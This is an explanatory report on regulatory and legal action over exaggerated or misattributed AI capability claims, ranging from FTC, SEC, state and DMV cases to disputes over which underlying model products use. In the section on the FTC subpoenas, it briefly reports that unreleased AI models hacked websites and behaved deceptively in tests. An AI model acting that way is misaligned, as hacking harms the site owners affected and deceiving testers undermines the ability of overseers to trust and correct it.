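Air AI marketed its "conversational AI" as able to handle phone calls in place of human staff. It also sold business coaching and licences to resell its software. In August 2025, the FTC voted 3–0 to sue the company, several related firms and three individuals in federal court in Arizona. In a later announcement, the FTC said it had alleged that Air AI misrepresented how well its services worked and how much buyers could earn. The FTC also alleged that Air AI failed to provide documents that sellers of business opportunities must give buyers, and refused refunds to people who met the company's own refund conditions.

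The parties settled in March 2026. The order permanently bans the defendants from selling business opportunities and from misrepresenting earnings or refund policies for any product, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The ban goes further than the orders against Workado and DoNotPay, which let those companies keep selling their products if they described them honestly.

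### Earnings from AI businesses

In some cases, the AI claims served mainly to make a promise of income believable. Click Profit charged tens of thousands of dollars to set up and run online shops for its customers, and said its AI would pick profitable products. When the FTC sued in March 2025, it alleged that more than a fifth of the Amazon shops had never sold anything and that another third had sold less than $2,500 worth of goods. The operators later accepted a permanent ban on selling business opportunities.

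The FTC accused Growth Cave of a similar deception. The company sold a plan for earning money from online courses and promised that AI software would do much of the work. The three business-opportunity cases in Operation AI Comply, against Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, also involved claims that AI would help make online shops profitable.

These cases are easier to prove than cases about a detector or a scanner because the FTC can compare the promised income with sales records. It does not need to test the software or even establish that it existed. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how the agency would judge a disputed claim about a capable model.

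### "Active Listening"

Cox Media Group, a broadcasting and marketing company, sold small businesses a service called Active Listening. Cox told them that AI would pick up conversations through phones, televisions and other smart devices, work out who was about to buy something, and show those people local advertisements. Cox bought the service from a smaller firm, MindSift, and resold it under its own name. MindSift worked with a third firm, 1010 Digital Works.

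In May 2026, the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were buying lists of email addresses from data brokers and reselling them at a large markup. In its complaint against the supplier, *In the Matter of MindSift LLC*, the agency said that the lists did not match the areas customers had paid to reach. They contained people from across the country, with only a fraction near the advertiser.

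The same complaint describes how the false claim passed from one company to the next. MindSift's presentations included the line "Yes, your devices are listening to you." When some of Cox's customers were sceptical, MindSift wrote replies for Cox to send them. In one, it claimed that voice-related behaviour made up 40% to 50% of the data. This false percentage, in a technical-sounding paragraph, probably reassured customers more than a slogan would have, and they had no way to check it.

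The firms also said that people had "opted in" to the listening, by which they meant that people had clicked through the terms of service for apps and devices, some of which mention access to the microphone. The FTC rejected this claim and added that if Active Listening had worked as advertised, collecting the recordings without proper consent would itself have broken Section 5.

The FTC also accused MindSift and 1010 Digital Works of giving Cox the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive its customers. Under this doctrine, a company that supplies false marketing material can be liable for what another company does with it. The doctrine could matter for AI products, many of which run on another developer's model. A wholesaler that supplied app makers with a different model from the one it named might be liable for the false name the apps then showed the public. An app maker that repeated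 the false name in good faith might be liable too, since the FTC does not have to prove intent.

The orders became final in August 2026 and will last for 20 years, according to the trade publication PPC Land. They bar the three firms from misrepresenting the features of their marketing services, their ability to target a particular area, their use of voice data, or people's consent to that use. None of the firms admitted wrongdoing.

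The firms must keep the material they relied on for any claim the orders cover, and any test or analysis that contradicts the claim, for five years after they last make it. The FTC's staff may also pose as customers to check on them. Similar terms would suit a company that had lied about its models. Investigators could subscribe anonymously, send the product test questions and compare the answers with the company's records.

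### How many cases, and how much money

Law firms and the FTC count these cases differently. Fleischaker (2026) writes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that the FTC began more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, but Fleischaker does not list them. Only four of the best-known cases date from that year: accessiBe, Click Profit, Workado and Air AI. The higher figure may include lesser-known schemes that used AI as a selling point.

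The FTC brought at least 15 cases between September 2024 and August 2026, counting each docket number as one case. Five were part of Operation AI Comply. Seven were against Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe, Click Profit, Workado, Air AI and Growth Cave. The Active Listening settlement counts as three because each firm has its own docket number. One of the 15, Rytr, did not concern a claim about what AI can do, and the FTC has since withdrawn its order.

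The companies paid very different amounts:

| Company | Payment | Other financial terms |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | None | None |
| IntelliVision | None | None |
| Evolv | None | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| Air AI | $50,000 | Judgment of $18 million, mostly suspended |
| DoNotPay | $193,000 | None |
| Cox Media Group, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works | $930,000 in total | Cox paid $880,000 and the others $25,000 each |
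| accessiBe | $1 million | None |

Air AI paid less than 0.3% of the $18 million judgment against it, so the judgment is a poor measure of what customers got back. The FTC could ask a court for money because it accused the company of breaking two FTC rules, on telemarketing and on business opportunities. But the company and its owners could not pay the full amount, the news site CFO Dive reported, and the suspension of the rest depends on their sworn statements about their finances.

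When companies accused only of breaking Section 5 pay money, it is usually because they agreed to. Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv did not have to pay. They face a greater financial risk if they offend again, because penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. A company that repeated its false claim in many advertisements could owe far more than it would have paid in refunds.

The FTC's position against companies that refuse to settle may have weakened. In March 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out an order that the FTC had issued through its in-house process against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax tax software. A company that sells nationwide can generally appeal to the same court. PPC Land points out that the ruling does not obviously affect settlements. It may still affect what companies are willing to sign, because the in-house process is the FTC's main route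 to refunds when no rule applies.

Many of the customers in these cases were businesses. Evolv sold to schools, accessiBe to website owners, and Air AI and Cox to small firms. Fleischaker notes that the FTC applies the same standards to claims made to businesses as to claims made to consumers. A software developer who pays for access to a model could therefore be a victim of deception under Section 5, just as a chatbot subscriber could.

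### The Rytr reversal

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and to seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The agency first acted on this in December 2025, when it cancelled its order against Rytr, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

Rytr sells a writing assistant that had a feature for generating customer reviews. In 2024, the FTC alleged that the feature wrote detailed, genuine-sounding reviews with little input from the user and without regard for accuracy, and that it had almost no legitimate use. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The agency accused Rytr of supplying the means to deceive and of engaging in an unfair practice. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering any service for writing reviews. Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak dissented. By the end of 2025, Ferguson chaired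 the commission, which had only one other member.

In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC held that the facts in its own complaint did not amount to a violation. It described three situations in which a supplier can be liable for providing the means to deceive:

- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

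The agency found that Rytr's case fit none of them. Rytr had not written any deceptive marketing material, and a customer could use the tool to draft an honest review. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any misuse, or even that anyone had published a false review. Ferguson had warned in his dissent that the makers of pencils and printers would also be liable under the original theory.

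The unfairness charge also failed because the complaint did not show that the tool was likely to cause consumers substantial injury or that any harm outweighed the benefits. The commissioners thought that people benefit from new tools even though nearly all tools can also be used illegally.

They were right that the complaint left out important facts. Their answer on what Rytr knew is less convincing, because some customers had generated thousands of reviews, according to Rytr's own records, and it is hard to see why one customer would need that many honest ones. An investigation might have found better evidence of what the company knew. But suspicion was weak grounds for the original order, which banned the whole feature, even for honest users.

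The Active Listening case shows that the FTC did not give up the wider doctrine. Five months after cancelling the Rytr order, it accused MindSift of supplying the means to deceive. MindSift had written false sales copy for Cox to use, which is the first of the three situations.

The reversal also did not loosen the rules on capability claims. Nobody had accused Rytr of exaggerating what its software could do. The FTC wrote that it would continue to hold companies accountable if they "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", and it cited the DoNotPay order as an example.

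The FTC's reasoning about innovation depended on its view that Rytr had broken no law. An order that corrects no violation has no benefit, so any burden it imposes is too much. The FTC did not say how it would weigh an order that corrects a real deception but is expensive for an AI company to follow. A company such as DoNotPay could ask for relief because of that expense, but the Rytr decision gives it little support.

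Since then, the FTC has settled with Air AI and brought the Active Listening cases. Fleischaker reports that Ferguson told the Senate in April 2026 that the agency encourages growth in AI by targeting "bad actors who undermine innovation through deception". In July, the FTC proposed a policy under which companies might be deceiving users if they steer their models' answers to comply with state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

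### Has any case turned on which model answered?

None of these 15 cases depended on which model produced an answer. A less prominent FTC case may have, but none is known.

Of the FTC's cases on exaggerated AI capability, the one against Workado comes closest to addressing which model a product uses. On its website, Workado referred to "our AI Detector" and listed blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays as its training material, without saying who had trained it. The FTC set out in detail that the model was a student project trained on research abstracts. But the complaint's only count concerns the claim of 98% accuracy, and the FTC used the model's origin to explain why that claim was wrong.

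If the detector had been 98% accurate on marketing copy, the FTC would have had a much harder case, because it would have needed to show that "our AI Detector" implied that Workado had built the model, and that customers cared who built it. Many buyers would not care as long as the detector worked.

The agency's complaints concerned false statements about what the service did. It did not object to Cox reselling another firm's service under its own name, which companies do routinely.

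The FTC relied on test results publicly available online in its Workado case and on a government benchmark in its IntelliVision case. To prove that an AI service had secretly used a cheaper model, the agency would want the company's own records. Unlike a subscriber, it can get them before filing a lawsuit. It does this with a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that requires a company to hand over documents or answer questions.

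### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, the FTC used that power against Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers. A spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation had begun that summer, after unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

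Each FTC demand for documents ran to more than 50 pages, according to an unnamed source cited by Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

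On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, though the agency would not name them. Anthropic was presenting its planned stock market listing to investors that day. It had warned them that it expected more government scrutiny than its competitors, and said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

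The inquiry is much more about safety than about model names, and no public report suggests that the FTC has asked either company which model answers its subscribers' requests. But the request for marketing materials could lead to that question. If a company advertises a safeguard, investigators can compare the advertisement with the company's internal records, as they compared Workado's 98% claim with the students' results. The safeguard may switch models, as when Anthropic's filters pass a flagged request to a less capable one, so the records could also show which model customers got.

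A civil investigative demand is not an accusation, and many investigations end without a case. Neither company appears to have been charged as of early December 2026.

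## Actions by other regulators, states and courts over AI capability claims

An exaggerated claim about AI can break several laws besides Section 5. A company that makes the claim to raise money may be committing securities fraud. State attorneys general can act under their own consumer laws, and an agency that licenses an industry can threaten to suspend a company's licence.

### Investment advisers that claimed to use AI

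The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced its first AI-washing settlements in March 2024. According to the SEC (2024), the Toronto investment adviser Delphia claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it used its clients' data to improve its AI's predictions of which companies were "about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia did not have the AI it described. Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and falsely described its forecasts as expert and AI-driven.

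Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the SEC's findings. The SEC's Marketing Rule forbids registered investment advisers from publishing advertisements that contain any untrue statement of material fact, so the SEC could penalise both firms without first having an order against them. The FTC usually needs such an order before it can penalise a firm.

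Delphia's customers were also investors, so securities law protected the people who used the product. Most AI companies sell their product to one group and their shares to another, and securities law directly protects only the investors.

### Presto's "own" technology and its hidden workers

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. The company settled with the SEC in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes what Presto told investors and how the system really worked.

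From November 2021 to September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on speech recognition technology that another company, Hi Auto, owned and operated. Presto supplied the wording for press releases and stock market filings that called the technology "our technology" and "Presto's speech recognition technology". One press release mentioned a partnership with Hi Auto, but the SEC found that this did not disclose to investors how heavily Presto relied on Hi Auto.

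The SEC found that the phrase "our technology" was misleading in itself, because it implied that Presto was using its own technology. This comes closer to action over an identity claim than anything in the FTC's cases. The FTC did not charge Workado over the phrase "our AI Detector", although others had built the model.

The two agencies were protecting people with different concerns. An investor in Presto needed to know whether the company owned anything valuable and whether a supplier could take it away. In August 2023, employees of an investment bank asked Presto whether Hi Auto was "providing the underlying AI technology" and whether Presto could keep serving its largest customer if Hi Auto stopped working with it. A person ordering food has neither concern. The Presto order therefore supports the view that "our AI" can be a factual claim about who made a model, but it does little to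 show that ordinary customers would find the claim material.

Presto began installing units with its own speech technology in September 2022. Between October 2022 and May 2023, it filed five registration statements, which companies must file before offering securities to the public. In each one, it claimed that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. But the software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to a worker, usually in the Philippines or India, who entered the order. The system then read a confirmation back to the customer. The first version could not process any order without this help.

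| Version of Presto Voice | In use from | Orders that needed an off-site worker |
|---|---|---|
| Hi Auto's technology | November 2021 or earlier | Some human support, but the SEC gave no figure |
| Presto's first version | September 2022 | 100% |
| Presto's later version | June 2023, as a pilot | About 70% |

Presto also told investors that the system had an "automated order completion" rate of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants, and a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. Presto counted an order as a success if no restaurant staff were involved, even if a worker overseas had typed it in, but investors would naturally take the figures to mean that no person was involved. Presto took the early figures from Hi Auto without verifying them, much as Workado had used the students' test score.

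Several executives saw the problem. One wrote in January 2023 that Presto was telling investors about accuracy above 95% without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". The SEC charged Presto under a provision that covers careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones, so it did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive investors.

Presto corrected its claims only after it learned that the SEC was investigating, and it did so in stages. In October 2023, it disclosed Hi Auto's role and the use of off-site workers. In November, it said that more than 70% of orders needed a worker's help. That was still misleading because, as the company explained in December, the figure applied only to the few restaurants testing its newest version. At most other restaurants, every order needed a worker's help. Even by Presto's generous definition, the average "non-intervention" rate of its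 own technology was 85%.

Presto raised about $65 million in two private share sales, in September 2022 and May 2023, while it was making misleading statements. The SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but imposed no penalty, after considering the company's poor finances and its cooperation. Nasdaq had already suspended trading in Presto's shares. A week before the order, Presto (2025) announced that a group of investors had bought its assets and would run the business as a private company. Private companies generally do not have to publish filings like those in which Presto had finally described its system accurately.

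### Why investors may learn the truth before customers

Publicly traded companies must file regular reports that include any further material information needed to avoid misleading investors. No general rule requires them to send customers a similar report. Anyone can read the filings, so a restaurant chain considering Presto Voice could have learned about the workers in late 2023, though a drive-through customer was much less likely to find out.

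Professional investors can also ask questions before they buy and decline to invest if they dislike the answers. In December 2022, ten months before Presto began correcting its filings, an asset manager who had met its executives told the company to be "front and center" about having only one commercial deployment and no patented technology. But investors did not all have the same access to the facts. An analyst who covered the shares did not know how many orders people were handling until the November 2023 filing.

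Securities class actions, in which shareholders sue as a group over their losses, rose 30% in the first half of 2026, according to Randall (2026), *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026*. Not all of these suits allege that a company exaggerated its AI. Investors in the health company CVS allege that it concealed how much of its profit came from using AI. In August 2026, a federal judge in New York let part of their case proceed, allowing claims that CVS had told "half-truths" about the effects of that use, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*.

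Counting every suit that involves an AI company would also overstate the number of disputes about what AI can do. For example, the start-up GenesisAI and its founder settled with the SEC in August 2026, but the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes alleged misstatements about revenue, valuation and customer demand.

Investors and customers may care about different facts. If a chatbot company quietly moved its subscribers to a cheaper model, investors might want to know about the saving and any risk of losing subscribers, but not which model answered a particular question. The company could satisfy them with a general statement about lower computing costs. Securities law is therefore more likely to reveal that a company has no AI, or depends on someone else's, than to show subscribers which model they are using today.

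### The prosecution of Nate's founder

Nate was a private start-up with a shopping app, so its investors had no public filings. They relied on what its founder, Albert Saniger, told them and on their own checks. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC filed a civil case. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the government has yet to prove its allegations.

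The app let a shopper buy something from almost any online store with a single tap. Nate said its AI would choose the right size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger told investors the app did this "without human intervention", apart from a few unusual cases. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand.

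Investors put more than $40 million into the company, or over $42 million according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). Some had asked about its automation during their checks. Prosecutors say that Saniger answered falsely, restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate, and told employees that the figures were a trade secret.

Investors would not have learned much from trying the product either. Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) recounts that Saniger allegedly told staff to process investors' orders first so that the investors would not become suspicious. If so, a smooth purchase showed only how Nate treated investors. Any test of an AI service can fail like this if the seller can recognise the tester.

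In June 2022, almost three years before the charges, the news site The Information published a report suggesting that Nate's claims about AI were false. The report made it harder for Nate to raise more money, and the company closed in 2023. Its investors lost tens of millions of dollars, while Saniger had allegedly profited by selling some of his shares.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *The First Real Test* (2026), describes the prosecution as the first of its kind to head for trial instead of a settlement, and argues that a verdict would help define the limits of liability for AI washing. As of June 2026, pretrial motions were due in September and a conference was scheduled for November 5. No verdict appears to have followed by early December.

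The trial may settle less than the firm hopes. If prosecutors can prove an automation rate near zero, the jury will mostly have to decide what Saniger said and knew, without having to decide how much human help a company can use before "automated" becomes false. Presto's pilot, in which the software handled about 30% of orders alone, would have raised that question more directly.

A criminal court has punished one executive for lying about an AI product. Kubient, an advertising technology company, sold software that was supposed to detect fake views of online advertisements. The company claimed in its stock market documents that the software had prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products, but the SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data. According to Quinn Emanuel, Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

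### A hallucination rate for hospitals

The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Hospitals need to know how often such software makes things up, and Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time when the attorney general investigated.

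In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces over the hallucination rate it claimed for its AI product (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement*, 2024). The attorney general had found that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. The announcement gives no alternative estimate, so the public cannot tell whether the claimed rate was wrong or by how much.

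Even if it is accurate, the figure "less than 1 per 100,000" is hard to interpret without a unit. If the unit is a summary, a hospital that produces 100,000 summaries should expect fewer than one severe error. If the unit is a word and a typical summary has 500 words, the same rate allows up to one severe error in every 200 summaries. The rate also depends on who decides which errors are "severe" and whether that person checks the summary against the full patient record.

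A tester who checks a random sample of outputs and finds no severe errors needs a sample of about 300,000 to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. When a company claims that errors are rare, a regulator could therefore learn a lot by asking how many outputs the company had checked.

The settlement addressed the missing definitions by requiring Pieces to clearly disclose what its accuracy figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The attorney general said the company had also agreed to make sure hospital staff understood how far they should rely on the product. This promise was useful because Pieces had marketed its software as writing clinical notes so that doctors and nurses "don't have to", and staff who believe that may check the notes less carefully.

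Texas could have sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims* (2024), but Pieces said the settlement was not financial. The company told HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years and that the attorney general can cancel it after one year on request. It also accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release.

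The hospitals benefit most from these terms, since they choose the software and their staff read its summaries. The attorney general's announcement does not mention notifying patients. A patient with an error in their summary would have to rely on a doctor or nurse to notice it.

### Tesla's product names

Tesla's dispute with California concerned the names of its cars' driver-assistance features, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which were also capability claims. From May 2021, Tesla's marketing also described a system designed to make short and long trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat, which the cars could not do.

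In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles filed accusations against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. An administrative judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and proposed suspending each licence for 30 days. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that the name "Autopilot" continued a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

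The DMV accepted the judge's findings in December 2025 but reduced the penalty. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that both names were misleading. The department permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or have its sales licence suspended. Tesla stopped using the term in its California marketing, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that neither suspension would take effect.

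The California DMV could threaten to stop Tesla's car sales in the state for a month because Tesla needs its permission to sell cars there. Losing those sales would have cost Tesla far more than most of the payments in the FTC's AI cases. Chatbot companies need no comparable licence to sell subscriptions, so a regulator that objected to a model's name would have less power to force a quick change.

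Tesla had to give up the name "Autopilot" but kept "Full Self-Driving" by adding "(Supervised)", a remedy like the one in *Royal Milling*. The words the flour companies added supplied a missing fact, but "(Supervised)" contradicts "Full Self-Driving", because a car that needs constant supervision is not fully self-driving. A buyer could easily remember the original name and forget the qualifier.

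Tesla sued to overturn the ruling on February 13, 2026, four days before the DMV announced that the company had complied. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the department labelled it a false advertiser without proving its case about consumers. According to KTVU's *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing*, Tesla had earlier said that "not one single customer" came forward to report a problem. Some owners told the station that they had never believed the car could drive itself.

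Under the FTC's test, a lack of complaints would not be a defence, because the agency can rely on its own reading of a clear claim. Interviews with owners are also weak evidence, because the legal test is what people understood when deciding whether to buy, and owners have since used the system and seen its warnings.

Tesla has a better argument for "Autopilot" than for "Full Self-Driving". Pilots still have to monitor an aircraft on autopilot, so the word does not plainly promise a car that needs no driver. A survey of prospective buyers would be valuable evidence of what they take it to mean. "Full Self-Driving Capability" much more plainly promises a car that drives itself, especially beside a sentence about trips that require no action by the driver.

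heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla considers itself unfairly portrayed as a fraud. A win could clear its record, but it would not by itself bring the old name back to showrooms. Tesla had already discontinued Autopilot in the United States in January 2026, according to Electrek.

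## Products that hide or misstate which model they use

Presto told investors that its order-taking system was "our technology" when it used another company's speech recognition software. Many AI products also depend on someone else's model. Most do so lawfully, and whether they mislead anyone depends on what the seller changed and what it told buyers.

### How one company's model becomes another's product

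The simplest method is to resell access to another company's model. The app sends each question to the developer through an API, then displays the answer under its own brand. The seller may have built a good interface and written a careful system prompt, but the developer still runs the model.

A company that wants more control can download an open-weight model and run it on its own or rented servers. It can rename the model and change nothing else, or train it further. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters using a fairly small set of example answers. Continued pretraining uses a much larger body of text, such as computer code. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. With any of these methods, the new model normally keeps the old one's design and starts from its parameters.

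Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method" but objects to rivals distilling Claude in breach of the company's terms. A distilled model answers from its own parameters, so a seller who names it correctly has told the truth about which model the product uses, even if the seller got the training data improperly.

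| What the seller did | What produces the answer | Is "our own model" fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent requests to another company's API | The other company's model | No |
| Renamed an open-weight model | The original model | No |
| Trained an open-weight model further | A changed version of the original | Sometimes |
| Trained a new model partly on a rival's outputs | The seller's model | Usually |
| Trained a new model without a rival's parameters or outputs | The seller's model | Yes |

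The third row causes the most trouble because "our own model" has two reasonable meanings: that the company shaped and controls the model, or that it built the model from the beginning. The seller may be liable if either meaning is false. Naming the original model next to the claim removes the ambiguity. "Built from scratch" has only the second meaning, so further training of someone else's model can't make it true.

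### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026, the company behind the code editor Cursor released Composer 2, a programming model that it advertised as "frontier-level coding intelligence". According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Cursor did not mention in the announcement that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer known as Fynn found out within hours by passing Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, which displays the messages an app sends. One message had a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and it quickly did so again.

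The identifier alone could not show how much of Kimi remained in Composer 2. But Cursor executive Lee Robinson confirmed within hours that the model came from Kimi, and co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the company should have disclosed this from the start.

The remaining question is how much Cursor changed. Robinson said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computation behind the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. That measures effort, not how much each company contributed to the model's ability. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) has better evidence, because it compares the two models on three programming tests:

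| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2, tested by Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | None given | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

The biggest gain, 25 points, came on a test that Cursor wrote from its own engineers' work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beat Kimi by 8.6 points when Cursor ran both models, but by only 0.7 points against Moonshot's own figure for Kimi. Cursor trained Composer 2 inside a copy of its product, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning to use Cursor's tools. Customers who use the model in Cursor still benefit from that.

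Cursor could therefore fairly call Composer 2 "our model", in the sense that it had shaped the model and not just relabelled Kimi. But the launch was more doubtful as evidence of what Cursor could build alone. VentureBeat read the announcement as an attempt to show that Cursor was a serious research lab, and readers who took it that way would have credited Cursor with Moonshot's work too. Naming Kimi in the announcement would have prevented this. Cursor said it would name the base model next time. Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

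### Reflection 70B

In an earlier dispute, the people involved never agreed on the central fact. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up OthersideAI, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open-source model. It was supposed to be a further-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but it did worse than that model when the testing company Artificial Analysis tried it, according to The Decoder (2024).

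Shumer said the uploaded files contained a mix of parameters from several models, and he gave selected testers private access to a version on a server. Artificial Analysis got better scores from that version, but still lower than Shumer had claimed. Air Street Press' *Reflections on Reflection* reports that Artificial Analysis also warned that it could not verify which model was behind the API.

Other people examined a hosted version and concluded that Claude was writing the answers. In *Report*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gileneo and other users argued over the evidence, which included the model's replies about its identity, its hidden instructions and its tokenisation, the way a model cuts text into pieces. A tester can limit an answer to a certain number of pieces and see where it breaks off. This is better evidence than asking a model its name, because models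 from different developers cut text differently.

One defender replied that anyone could download Reflection and run it, but the accusation concerned the server, not the download. The defender also objected, more fairly, that nobody could reproduce the results.

Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive ran the server, agreed that some of the strange behaviour was reproducible but denied using Claude's API or filtering words out of the answers. He also said that Shumer had no access to the server or its code, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*. The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) quotes Shumer's concession that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported".

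The failure to match the advertised scores has been admitted, but the use of Claude remains an allegation with some technical support. Air Street Press states as fact that the hosted version was a "Claude wrapper", but the public evidence can't establish that without the server's records.

### "From scratch" in South Korea

Claims about a model's origin can also affect who gets public money. In 2025, South Korea's government chose five teams to compete for support in building national AI models, which it expected them to develop independently. In January 2026, the head of a rival start-up accused one team, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. The accusation was based on a close match between the two models' normalisation parameters, a small set of numbers that keep the signals inside a model at a workable scale.

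Upstage responded by showing its training records and intermediate versions of the model at a public session, and the accuser apologised. The match was weak evidence because these parameters often start at the same value and stay fairly close to it, so they can look alike in unrelated models. A company that trained a model from scratch should have records like Upstage's, and a regulator could ask for them.

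Another team, Naver Cloud, admitted using a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, which turns images into numbers that the rest of the model can process. Naver argued that the core of its model was its own work, but the science ministry ruled that the model did not meet the independence requirement and dropped the team from the competition. Naver's argument might still have been good enough to defend an advertisement that said "our model" and named the Qwen component.

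### Did Claude answer for Kimi?

The most serious recent allegation came on September 10, 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* accused the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their users' requests to Claude.

The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that Moonshot allegedly forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests during ten days of observation, using 5,380 accounts that Anthropic considers fraudulent. Most of the requests went to Claude Opus, and Moonshot presented the answers to its customers. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded selected users' requests that arrived through other companies' coding assistants.

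Dellinger (2026), in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims They Route Requests*, reports much larger figures: more than 23 million user inputs from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days. Anthropic says the two companies used Claude's responses as training data. The totals do not show how many of those responses customers saw. Even the 300,000 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests Kimi handled in the same ten days.

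Anthropic competes with Moonshot and DeepSeek, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its claims. Those records should be good evidence of which requests reached Claude, but they do not directly show what Kimi users saw. A follow-up question that included Claude's previous answer would suggest that the user had seen that answer. Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek had not replied to a reporter who asked outside office hours. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told customers that a third party might receive their requests.

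China's internet regulator is investigating both companies, according to Dellinger, who cites the news site The Information. The regulator had not announced a finding by early December. A user whose Kimi app calls itself Claude cannot easily tell whether Moonshot trained its model on Claude's answers or Claude is replying.

### When the tested model is not the one released

A company can also mislead buyers about its own models by advertising one version's score under another version's name. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), which put Maverick second on the leaderboard. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation but released a different one. The released version ranked about 32nd when LMArena added it.

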